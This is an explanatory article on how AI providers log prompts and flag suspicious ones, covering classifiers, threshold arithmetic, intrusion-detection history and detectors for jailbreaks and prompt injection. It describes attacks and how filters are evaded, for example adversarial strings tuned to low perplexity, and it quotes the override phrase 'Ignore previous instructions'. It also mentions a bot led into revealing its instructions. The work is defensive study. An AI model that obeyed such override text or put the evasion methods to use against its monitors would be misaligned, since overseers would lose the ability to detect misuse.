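# Prompt logging and real-time flagging of suspicious prompts in deployed AI systems

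## What happens to a prompt in a monitored AI system

Prompt logging means storing what people send to an AI system and the answers they receive. Real-time flagging means automatically scoring the same material, while the user waits, for signs of an attack on the system or of dangerous intent. Companies that run AI models do both, and their staff read some of what the software flags. A prompt here is any input to a model, whether typed text, an uploaded file, or a request that a program sends on a user's behalf.

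Suppose a user of a writing app asks how a certain poison acts on the body and says it is for a novel. Crime writers need to know this and can find it in a library book. But the wording alone isn't enough to tell a crime writer from someone who plans to poison a relative and is using the novel as an excuse, or from someone who is thinking of taking the poison.

### What the checks look for

Some checks screen for attacks on the AI system itself, such as jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give help that its developers trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, someone places instructions in a prompt, or in other material the model reads, to override those of the system's operator or user. The operator's standing instructions to the model are called the system prompt, which users usually cannot see.

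A user can be the victim of a prompt injection without typing anything unsafe. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a finance analyst who asks an AI tool to summarise a news article. The link to the article contains a hidden instruction to make the summary negative, the tool passes the whole link to the model, and the analyst gets a slanted summary. The audit log of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, therefore separates attacks by source. According to Microsoft, the JailbreakDetected field marks an attack in the user's own prompt, and the XPIADetected field marks one that came from a file.

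Other checks are meant to detect misuse, where a user tries to do harm with the system rather than attack it, for example by asking outright for a phishing email. Still others concern people who are in danger or who may be dangerous to others. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) covers both groups. The company looks for signs that a user of its chatbot, ChatGPT, is planning violence, and it trains ChatGPT to direct users in distress to crisis services.

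The question about the poison could set off any of these checks. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a forbidden request reframed as fiction among its examples of hostile input. A detector that has learned this pattern will sometimes flag prompts from real novelists.

### Who keeps a log

At least two companies handle the question. The provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, runs the model. The writing app belongs to a business that pays the provider for access through an API, an interface that lets one company's software call another's. Each company can keep its own log. The business may know the user's name and email address and hold the draft of the novel, while the provider has the text that the app sends it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* also recommends that businesses attach a "safety identifier" to each request,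 a stable code made by hashing the user's email address or account number to conceal it. The provider can then connect one user's prompts without learning who the user is.

Businesses also have tools to monitor their users. Microsoft offers customers of its Azure cloud service a dashboard that scores each of their users for abuse from 0 to 1, based on the user's requests and behaviour. Microsoft advises customers to check the score against other evidence before slowing or suspending a user's access.

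A business may also use a provider's models through a cloud company. When a business uses Anthropic's models through Google's cloud, Google checks for images of child sexual abuse separately from Anthropic's filters, according to Google's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. For the outside models that Google designates "Advanced AI", both Google and the provider run automated tools on the logged prompts and answers.

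### While the user waits

The app combines the question with the system prompt and the earlier conversation to build the full input. Zhang and colleagues divide a prompt's path into eight stages: (1) the user submits the prompt; (2) the app looks up which tools are available; (3) the app sends an assembled prompt to the model, which may consult databases or stored memory; (4) the model drafts a plan; (5) the app runs the chosen tools; (6) the app assembles a final prompt; (7) the model writes the answer; and (8) the app delivers it. The question about the poison needs no tools, so it skips the middle stages.

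Before the model processes a prompt, the software may clean the text, which is called sanitisation. For example, converting the text to standard characters exposes invisible ones. Zhang and colleagues recommend logging how much the raw text differs from the standardised version, because a large difference may mean that someone has hidden something in the prompt.

The system then scores the prompt automatically. Anthropic does this with Claude models that are prompted or specially trained to act as classifiers. Several can run at once, each checking for one type of violation, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). A classifier may produce a threat score, a number for how likely or how severe a suspected violation is. The system acts when the score exceeds a threshold, and one system can have several thresholds. If the question scores 0.46 for misuse, and the thresholds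 are 0.40 for a flag and 0.80 for a block, the system will flag it and let it through.

Scoring takes time, so Zhang and colleagues favour a cascade that runs every prompt through fast fixed rules and sends only the risky or unclear ones to a language model. They also suggest comparing a classifier's label for a prompt with the prompt's embedding, a numerical representation of its meaning. If the classifier labels the prompt harmless on its surface but the embedding lies close to those of known dangerous requests, they treat the mismatch as a sign of possible deception. An honest question about poison for a novel could well produce the same mismatch and be flagged.

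The system can respond to a high score without refusing. Anthropic may add instructions to the system prompt so the model answers more carefully. OpenAI may hold back the answer while it runs further checks, and if the prompt fails them, the user sees no text. OpenAI tells users in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that a notice about such a check does not by itself mean the company has found a violation.

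The model then writes its answer, and its training acts as a further control on what it says. OpenAI aims to let ChatGPT discuss violence for factual or educational reasons without giving detailed, operational instructions. A model trained this way might describe the symptoms the poison causes and how a doctor would recognise them, but leave out doses.

Another check can run on the answer as it is generated. On Anthropic's API, a classifier can stop an answer partway through, and the app then receives the stop reason "refusal" with a category such as "cyber". A refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns developers that a classifier's refusal counts as a successful response, so a business that monitors only its error rate will miss it. After such a refusal, the app has to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered it, or clear the conversation,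 or the refusals will continue.

### How often a flag is right

Three measures describe how well a classifier does this work. The counts below are invented, for a classifier that reads 10,000 prompts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful prompts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All prompts | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags (90 of 100, or 90%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags (198 of 9,900, or 2%). Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful (90 of 288, or about 31%).

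Because harmful prompts are rare, a classifier that wrongly flags only one harmless prompt in fifty still produces more than two false alarms for every correct one. The novelist's prompt is among the 198 false alarms. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the ten harmful prompts the classifier missed, but it would also produce more false alarms.

### What the log holds

The system stores the exchange as a record. Zhang and colleagues list what to collect at each stage but do not prescribe a single format. The invented record below combines items from their list with fields like those Microsoft logs for Copilot.

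| Field | Entry for the novelist's question | What an analyst can find with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 December 2026, 21:14:07 | The order of events; sudden bursts of activity |
| Account | Hashed identifier 7f3a | Other prompts from the same user; repeated violations |
| Session | 20418, sixth turn | What led up to the question |
| App and model | Writing app, model version 5.2 | Whether a problem affects one product or one version |
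| Prompt | How does this poison act on the body? It's for my novel. | The exact request; rewordings of refused requests |
| Answer | Symptoms and treatment, no doses | Whether the user obtained anything dangerous |
| Tools called | None | Files and web pages the model read; the source of an injection |
| Scores | Misuse 0.46, jailbreak 0.22, self-harm 0.08 | Cases near a threshold; scores that rise during a conversation |
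| Action taken | Allowed, flagged for later review | Whether the checks worked as intended |

Real logs vary in how much of this they contain. Microsoft's published Copilot schema has fields for the user, the time, the host application and the model version. It also lists each file that Copilot opened, with the file's sensitivity label and any policy that blocked access, but it identifies prompts and answers only by number. The full text is stored elsewhere, and investigators need separate tools to retrieve it, according to TechInformed's report on a Microsoft guide for investigators. An analyst who starts from the audit log would therefore see that somebody sent a suspicious prompt, and which files Copilot opened, before reading the prompt.

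Companies also differ in which exchanges they store. Google logs every prompt and answer for the outside models it calls Advanced AI, including Claude Fable and GPT Astra, and keeps them for up to 30 days. It may log a customer's prompts to its own ordinary models only after a classifier has detected something suspicious.

Logging can also expose sensitive data. Zhang and colleagues describe a travel assistant that books a flight correctly while its logging software stores the customer's unmasked card number where staff can read it. They recommend tracking the share of sensitive fields that the software masks before storage and treating any drop as a serious warning.

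### After the answer

Real-time checks run before an answer is delivered, so they can still change or block it. Later checks work from the log. They cannot take back what the user has read, but they can lead to action against the account, extra checks on its future prompts, or a report to the police. They can also use more context, which helps because, as OpenAI points out, a message that seems harmless alone may look different within a long conversation or across several conversations.

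Microsoft (2026) recommends that investigators first check who used the system and when, then what the system accessed for them, and only then the alerts. This order helps keep investigators from reading too much into a flag. According to TechInformed, Microsoft's guide describes a positive JailbreakDetected field as a potential signal, not a confirmed attack. More than 50 Copilot events from one user in an hour are worth checking, but a heavy user or an automated process can also produce that many.

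An analyst reviewing the question about the poison would look at the account's other sessions. Zhang and colleagues regard repeated, near-identical rewordings of refused requests as a strong sign of an attempted jailbreak, and they also advise watching for safety scores that worsen from turn to turn. If the sessions contained twelve chapters of a manuscript, a jailbreak attempt would seem less likely.

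Human reviewers see only part of what the software flags. At OpenAI, trained staff review the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour. They then dismiss the case, send it for closer review, or decide that the user has broken the rules or may carry out violence. At Microsoft, reviewers confirm or correct the automatic classification, and a manager must approve their access to the text.

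A monitored system can allow a prompt, warn the user, refuse, end the chat, suspend the account, or refer the user to the police or another authority. The later responses in that list mostly depend on the log. A warning often comes first, and OpenAI tells users that it does not in itself mean a suspension. When a business using GPT-5 or a later model repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the business's access to the model. Safety identifiers let OpenAI block one user without blocking the app's other customers, but it says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier.

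Findings from the log also affect the real-time checks. If an account has recently sent many biological or cybersecurity requests that OpenAI's systems classify as risky, OpenAI can run extra checks on every request from that account, including requests on other subjects. Some businesses have zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their prompts and answers after processing them. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company blocks individual suspicious requests from these customers, in addition to applying the account-level limits that other customers face.

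Referral to the police is the rarest step. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and it does not require the user to have named a target, a means and a time. A user who loses an account can appeal. The novelist will probably not need to appeal or explain the plot, because a reviewer who opens the session and finds the manuscript has good reason to dismiss the flag.

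## Intrusion alarms and moderation scores, 1987 to 2022

Security staff were searching logs for signs of misuse decades before people could query language models. These logs were audit records from shared computers, showing who had opened which file or run which program, and when. According to a timeline in the textbook chapter *A Historical Perspective*, James P. Anderson suggested in a 1980 report for a classified customer that audit records could reveal misuse. In 1987, Dorothy Denning of the research institute SRI International described a system that would look for misuse automatically in real time.

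Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* is based on the hypothesis that a break-in or other abuse leaves an abnormal pattern in the audit records. The system keeps a statistical profile of each user's normal behaviour, compares every new record with it, updates the profile where necessary, and reports any deviations. Suppose a payroll clerk opens an average of 20 files a day, with a standard deviation of 5. Opening 24 files in a day would be ordinary, but opening 60 would be eight standard deviations above the average and would raise an alarm. The alarm doesn't show whether a thief is using the clerk's password or the clerk is preparing the annual accounts.

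Denning kept the model independent of any particular computer, application or type of attack, so it needs little change to work on records of prompts. Microsoft's advice to investigate any user with more than 50 Copilot events in an hour is a crude check of this kind, because it applies one fixed limit to everybody, whereas Denning's system would learn a separate limit for each user.

### Signatures and anomalies

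Denning's method is anomaly detection, which treats anything unusual for a user as suspect. In signature detection, staff instead decide in advance what an attack looks like, and the system searches for matches. A signature for prompts might be the text of a known jailbreak.

Stefan Axelsson compared signature and anomaly detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Signatures catch known attacks quickly and with little computing power, but they miss attacks that nobody has described yet, and the list needs constant updating. A more general signature catches more variants of an attack but also raises more false alarms. Anomaly detection can catch a new attack, or an employee who abuses legitimate access, but it uses more computing power, and an attacker may be able to train the system to treat the abuse as normal.

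In 1988, researchers were already proposing to combine the two methods. The timeline in *A Historical Perspective* lists SRI's own prototype, which the US Navy began funding in 1985, as the first system to use both statistics and rules. Prompt monitoring later adopted both methods. The moderation classifiers described below are closer to signature detection because people choose the categories beforehand, but the classifiers generalise from examples and don't need an exact match.

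### The base-rate argument

Both methods face an arithmetic problem that Axelsson first raised in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). It concerns the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful. Axelsson explains it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, though most people guess that illness is likely. Among a million people, the test finds 99 of the 100 who are ill, but it also comes back positive for 9,999 who are healthy.

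Bayes' rule gives the exact figure. For a classifier that flags prompts, it reads:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all prompts that are both harmful and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share that are harmless but flagged. When harmful prompts are very rare, the second share is much larger than the first unless the false-positive rate is tiny.

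Axelsson applied Bayes' rule to a small computer installation that produces a million audit records a day. With two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, 2 in every 100,000 records would be part of an intrusion. If a detector caught all of them and had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be right. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be right. If the detector caught 70% of the intrusion records at the lower false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms would still be right.

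A large AI provider has far more to read. Suppose users send 10 million prompts a day and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier has recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which sounds excellent. It catches 95 of the 100. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless prompts, or about 10,000. In the formula:

(0.00001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.95 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0094

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. The table shows how much changes when only the false-positive rate improves.

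| False-positive rate | Correct flags a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

Improving recall barely raises precision here. If the classifier in the top row flagged all 100 harmful prompts, its precision would rise from 0.94% to 0.99%.

Running a second check on the flagged prompts, an arrangement called a cascade, helps much more. If the second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first check's, it would keep about 90 of the 95 harmful prompts and only about 10 of the 10,000 harmless ones, for a precision of 90%. But independence is an optimistic assumption, since both checks could easily flag a novelist's harmless question about poison.

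Axelsson compared published test results with the required false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. The anomaly detectors raised false alarms at least ten times too often. The best signature detector in a test for the US defence research agency DARPA came close to the required rate, but the detectors in that test did much worse on attacks that were new to them. Axelsson could not get the test data and left open whether the results would hold in the field.

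Axelsson cited studies of industrial plants suggesting that operators stop trusting a device when half its alarms are false. Reviewers of flagged prompts now face the same problem. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* later proposed "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all.

The weak point in Axelsson's argument, as the article admits, is that its base rate was an assumption. OpenAI later measured some for prompts.

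### OpenAI's first filter

OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its language model GPT-3 in June 2020. The company had expected people to use it for political influence campaigns, so it limited how long the model's outputs could be. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the limits had little effect on violations. Many of the hundreds of people OpenAI stopped from misusing GPT-3 were doing things it had not foreseen or had thought would be rare, such as writing spam for dubious medical products or acting out racist fantasies. Existing test datasets often didn't reflect the misuse OpenAI was seeing, and the company built its own classifiers.

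The early content filter for GPT-3 sorted text into three classes: 0 for safe, 1 for sensitive and 2 for unsafe. In the forum thread *How does the content filter work?*, an OpenAI employee told a developer that the filter was built "to err on the side of caution". OpenAI still accepts some false alarms for the same reason, according to OpenAI's *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?*

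The filter's label of 2 counted only if its log-probability was above −0.355, a probability of about 70%. Otherwise, the developer's software was supposed to use whichever of the other two labels was more likely. In *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names output as unsafe*, the developer Osho described a list beginning with bee, mouse and duck that got a 2 and cleared the threshold by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The first reply in the thread read the rule backwards and told Osho that the text was fine. Another user then pointed out the mistake.

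False alarms had worse consequences in AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, a new monitoring system revealed that some players' words were leading the game to write sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI demanded immediate action from Latitude, the game's developer. Latitude turned on a moderation system, and players complained that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" triggered a warning.

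Latitude later acknowledged that it had automatically banned innocent players. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, the company adds that many players were not at fault for the offending text, because the data used to adapt the model to the game contained unsafe material. Latitude also had staff read players' stories to comply with OpenAI's policy. Players called this an invasion of privacy, and Latitude stopped the practice in August 2021.

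### The moderation classifier of 2022

In August 2022, Markov, Zhang and colleagues announced a replacement, the Moderation endpoint, in *New and improved content moderation tooling*. Developers could send it text and receive scores, and it was free to use on content from OpenAI's API. Their accompanying paper, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), explains how OpenAI built it.

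The classifier gives each text eight scores. Five are for the main categories of sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three are for severe subcategories: sexual content involving minors, hate that includes threats or calls for violence, and extremely graphic violence. The model is a small version of GPT with eight separate output parts instead of the usual one that predicts the next word. Markov and colleagues found that the categories interfered with each other less when they had separate outputs than when they shared one.

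In a sample of users' prompts, 0.04% contained self-harm content and 0.017% contained threatening hate. If a classifier had 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate in both categories, about 28% of its self-harm flags would be correct, compared with about 14% of its threatening-hate flags, because threatening hate is rarer.

Rare categories are also hard to learn. A random sample of 2,000 prompts would contain roughly one about self-harm, and labelling the rest would teach the classifier very little about it. Markov and colleagues therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose its next training examples:

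1. OpenAI draws a large random sample of real user traffic, masks personal information and has the current classifier score it.
2. Software selects some examples at random, some with high scores and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
3. People label the selected examples, OpenAI trains a new classifier on them, and the cycle starts again.

They tested the method over three rounds, each time choosing about 2,000 examples from 500,000. About 40% of these examples belonged in at least one undesired category, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. Threatening hate was 22 times as common as in the random selection, but still made up only 0.67% of the examples the method chose.

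Training on real traffic greatly improved detection of self-harm content, as measured by AUPRC, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. A classifier trained only on public data scored 0.063. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised this to 0.086, and adding 60,000 labelled examples from OpenAI's own traffic raised it to 0.621. Providers therefore have a reason to keep prompts for training classifiers, apart from any need to catch particular users.

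The low base rate also made overall accuracy useless for checking the labels, since an annotator who marked every text as free of self-harm would be right more than 99.9% of the time. OpenAI's auditors instead looked at ten texts in each category that annotators had labelled as undesired and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%.

Earlier versions of the classifier rated the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues countered this with pairs of artificial sentences, one applying an insult to a group of people and the other applying the same insult to an object, but they could not remove the bias completely. The word "gay" could still raise the hate score. Only about 5% of the training examples were in languages other than English. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) still warned that safety classifiers often flag too much text about marginalised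 groups.

The choice of categories mattered as much as the training. In the forum thread *Moderation Endpoint vs Content Filter alpha*, a developer complained that the endpoint let through a crude insult that the old filter had caught, apparently because the endpoint had no category for general offensiveness. *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023) tested filters on language models' answers to dangerous requests and found that OpenAI's classifier recognised 4% of the unsafe answers about scams and none of those about illegal items, because it had no category for either. The classifier also missed every unsafe answer about physical harm, even though it had a category for violence.

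### From a score to a threat level

A moderation score is the classifier's confidence that content belongs in a category, not a measure of how much harm the content could do. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the current guide for developers, gives the example of a war film frame that scores 0.86 for violence. The score is reasonable because the frame shows violence, but nobody is in danger. OpenAI tells developers to treat scores as signals and not to block content automatically.

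Software that blocks on such scores will block a lot of fiction. Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* describes an audit in which researchers ran the scripts of real television shows through OpenAI's moderation endpoint. 69% would have failed, including some rated PG, and violence was a very frequent reason.

A company has to calibrate a score before using it as a probability. In a calibrated system, about 80% of the texts that score 0.80 belong in the category. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) lists calibrated scores among the improvements in the successor to the 2022 classifier. Calibration can fail when the base rate changes. If a company calibrates its scores on a test set in which half the prompts are harmful, a score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. In live traffic, where perhaps one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the same evidence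 gives odds of 4 to 999, or a probability of 0.4%. Scores can also shift when the provider updates the model, and OpenAI warns developers that they may then need to recalibrate their own rules.

Severity has to be measured separately, and one way is to train the classifier to sort texts into severity bands. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the company's older moderation service gave a yes-or-no answer for each type of content, and the newer one uses several levels. Microsoft's *Content filter severity levels* defines four levels for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The table gives some of the definitions for two categories, with numbers from Microsoft's *Transparency Note*.

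| Severity | Violence | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | History, news, hunting and sport | Statistics, medical information, first aid |
| Low (2) | Fictional violence without endorsement; personal experiences | Fictional characters planning suicide; personal experiences, including seeking help |
| Medium (4) | Threats; seeking or giving instructions for a violent act | Mocking victims; seeking or giving instructions for self-harm |
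| High (6) | Terrorist propaganda; planning attacks | Seeking or giving instructions for suicide; glorifying it |

The system could place the question about poison from the previous section in the low band if it seems to be for a novel, medium if the user seems to want to poison someone else, and high if the user seems to be considering suicide. In the example in Microsoft's *Content filter annotations*, the filter blocks medium and high content and lets low content through, so whether the novelist got an answer would depend on the system's guess about the user's purpose.

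Customers can set a different threshold for each category. Microsoft's "low" setting flags everything of low severity or above, and "high" flags only the most severe content. The page labels "low" the least restrictive setting and "high" the most restrictive, which contradicts its own description of what they flag.

A threat level has to combine likelihood with harm. Flagging a prompt makes sense when the expected cost of letting it through is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm. If the score is a calibrated probability, the threshold follows directly:

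threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing spam does as much damage as wrongly flagging a harmless advertisement, the threshold for spam is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 0.5. If missing a request for help with a weapon is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for those requests is 1 ÷ (1 + 999), or 0.001. A system that used 0.5 for both would miss a prompt with a 30% chance of being a real attempt to build a weapon, while one that used 0.001 for both would flag nearly every advertisement users asked the model to write.

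The same weights can rank prompts by expected harm. A prompt that is 90% likely to be spam scores 0.9, and one that is 2% likely to be a weapons request scores about 20. The second should get attention sooner, although it is probably harmless.

The right threshold also depends on what the flag triggers. A threshold of 0.001 might suit a brief extra check that the user hardly notices. Of the prompts that score 0.001, 999 in 1,000 would be harmless, which is tolerable only if the next step is very minor. If a wrongful refusal is 50 times as bad as that check, the threshold for refusing rises to 50 ÷ 1,049, or just under 0.05. A system could therefore send a prompt that scores 0.01 for further checks while still letting the model answer it.

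Somebody has to choose the number 999 by judging how much worse one outcome is than another, because no test can supply it. Providers leave part of that judgement to their customers. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lets customers choose a blocking threshold for each of several types of harm, but they can't adjust the filter for child sexual abuse material.

Classifiers also recognise some categories more reliably than others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports AUPRC ranging from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. A threshold that gives few false alarms in one category may give many in another, even if the company considers both harms equally serious.

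### What replaced the 2022 classifier

The model in that document is the direct successor, which OpenAI released in September 2024 and built on the much larger GPT-4o. It accepts images as well as text, and it did better than its predecessor in 98% of the 40 languages tested. It now has 13 categories, including some for advice on violent and nonviolent wrongdoing that cover part of the gap *SimpleSafetyTests* found. OpenAI was still offering the model to developers in mid-2026, and it uses an internal version for ChatGPT, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*.

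A bigger change was to give a general language model a written policy and ask it to judge the text. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* reports that this cut the time needed to revise a content policy to hours. In the tests of *SimpleSafetyTests*, GPT-4 with such a prompt also outperformed OpenAI's moderation classifier, recognising 95% of unsafe answers and 88% of safe ones, compared with 29% and 81% for the classifier. But running a large model on every prompt is expensive, so developers went on to train smaller guard models.

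The moderation score has become one signal among several. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* still recommends the free moderation classifier to developers, but separately lists the company's own safeguards, which are safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks and monitoring for misaligned behaviour by the model.

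## Detecting strange text and attempts to reach restricted material, 2022 to 2025

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted the result of asking GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore that request and write "Haha pwned!!", and GPT-3 followed it. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), the programmer Simon Willison named the trick prompt injection. Willison explained that developers were building apps by joining their own instructions and the user's text into one string, so the model could not reliably tell them apart. That same week, Twitter users got a recruitment company's bot to reveal its instructions and threaten the president.

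In July 2023, researchers published a way to generate jailbreaks automatically. Their software searched for a string of characters that would make a model likely to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Strings developed on freely available models also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*.

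Both discoveries encouraged the belief that attacks look different from ordinary text, because early injections reused a few stock phrases and the machine-made strings were gibberish. The belief held up well for gibberish, but many attacks that people write themselves read like any other prompt.

### Keyword and pattern rules

The simplest detector searches a prompt for listed words or patterns, as signature detection did in older intrusion alarms. One pattern can cover many phrases. For example, a pattern that accepts "ignore", "disregard" or "forget", followed by "previous", "earlier" or "prior", and then "instructions" or "commands", matches 18 phrases. Vigil, an open-source scanner from 2023, has rules of this kind. In the example from Vigil's *Security scanner for LLM prompts*, the prompt "Ignore previous instructions" matches a rule in the category "Instruction Bypass".

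An analyst can see which rule raised an alarm, but the rules, like older signatures, miss anything nobody has listed. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, ran Vigil and two similar tools on 11,000 prompts designed to extract an app's system prompt. They expected Vigil's rules to match 27.3% of the prompts, because three of their eleven groups of attacks contained an undisguised command to ignore earlier instructions. The rules matched only 24.8% because they lacked one synonym.

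Rules also flag text that only discusses attacks. In *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022), Willison recalled web forums that tried to stop attacks by removing anything resembling HTML, so nobody could use the forums to discuss HTML. A filter for prompt injection would similarly stop an app from translating Willison's article about prompt injection.

### Similarity to known attacks

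A scanner can catch some rewordings by comparing meanings. Vigil's similarity search works as follows:

1. The operator loads a store of known attacks, each with its embedding.
2. When a prompt arrives, the same embedding model converts it into numbers.
3. The software looks for the stored attacks closest to the prompt.
4. If any of them is closer than a set distance, the software raises an alarm.

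Vigil uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The distance is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. In Vigil's example, the prompt "Ignore previous instructions" is already in the store, so its distance from the nearest match is almost exactly 0. Its distance is 0.032 from "Ignore earlier instructions" and 0.071 from "Ignore preceding instructions".

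The distance threshold determines how loose a match can be. Vigil's default was 0.4, but Gakh (2024), in *Performance Comparison of Early Prompt Injection Detection Solutions*, found that this caused too many false alarms and started with 0.2 instead. Gakh and Bahsi later settled on about 0.17. At that threshold, the search flagged 85.9% of the attacks and 1% of harmless prompts.

Results also depend on what is in the store. Rebuff, another open-source tool that runs a similar search, caught 71.8% of plain requests for the system prompt when their letters were replaced with lookalike characters. After Gakh and Bahsi added disguised prompts to the store, Rebuff caught 99.7%.

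Confirmed attacks in a company's prompt log are therefore worth adding to the store. Rebuff can add some automatically, which is why Pienaar and Anver (2023) call it "self-hardening". But a false alarm in the store would cause the system to flag similar harmless prompts. Gakh and Bahsi recommend that someone check prompts flagged only by a trained classifier before adding them.

### Perplexity

Rules and similarity search both need examples of attacks. Perplexity does not, because it measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. The model reads a prompt one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a prompt of n tokens:

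PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity filter flags any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold. Suppose a language model assigns the four tokens in a prompt probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their natural logarithms are −0.693, −1.386, −0.693 and −1.386, which average −1.040. Reversing the sign and taking the exponential gives a perplexity of 2.83, the same as if every token had a probability of 1 in 2.83. If all four tokens had a probability of 0.01, the perplexity would be 100.

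Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, tested the idea with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They used 50 hours of computing time to generate 1,407 prompts with the published attack software, and collected 79 human-written jailbreaks and about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the machine-generated prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. All of them were above 200 except some failed attacks that still contained the software's starting text, a row of exclamation marks.

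But some ordinary prompts had a perplexity ten times as high as the attacks. Many of these prompts were very short, while the attacks were long because the software had added a string to a complete request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 working machine-made attacks in the test set and none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks.

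Alon and Kamfonas compared the classifier with a simple perplexity threshold of 1,000 using the F2 score, which combines precision and recall but gives more weight to recall. The classifier scored 94.2% and the threshold scored 87.2%. The classifier's score corresponds to one or two false alarms among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts. However, most of those prompts came from research datasets of instructions and reading passages, and Alon and Kamfonas acknowledged that they needed more data from real conversations.

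Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) found many more false alarms in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a set of plainly worded harmful requests, so all of those requests passed. They tested one filter that scored the whole prompt and another that flagged the prompt if any 10-token window was above the threshold.

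Measuring perplexity in windows helps because a long ordinary passage can hide a short strange one. Suppose a prompt has 90 tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, followed by 10 with a probability of 0.0001 each. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 20, but the perplexity of a window containing just the last 10 tokens is 10,000.

Both filters caught nearly all the machine-made attacks. Jain and colleagues then changed the attack software to optimize for low perplexity as well. At one setting, its attacks almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one, and the attacks became much less effective.

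The filters also flagged ordinary prompts. The whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% and the windowed filter 8.9%, averaged over the five models that Jain and colleagues used to calculate perplexity. With one of those models, the windowed filter flagged 16%. The researchers concluded that refusing one ordinary request in ten would be "untenable". They suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences, such as paraphrasing, or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

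Later work confirmed that gibberish is easy to detect. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) concerns secret prompts that a model's owner can use to prove that someone is running a stolen copy. In its tests, a small, newer model separated 128 machine-made prompts of this kind from real users' queries almost perfectly.

### Ordinary text with high perplexity

A single typing error can raise a sentence's perplexity more than reversing its meaning does. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". Only the misspelled sentence would exceed a threshold of 1,000.

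Alon and Kamfonas also found high scores for code, mathematics, unusual symbols and languages other than English, especially in short prompts. A language model best predicts the kind of text it has seen most often, and GPT-2 was trained mainly on English web pages. It may therefore predict an ordinary Finnish sentence poorly. Code contains names that programmers made up, which are also hard to predict.

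Pasted data can be unpredictable for any model. If a model reads a random serial number in groups of three digits, each group is one of 1,000 equally likely possibilities, so even the best possible prediction gives a perplexity of 1,000.

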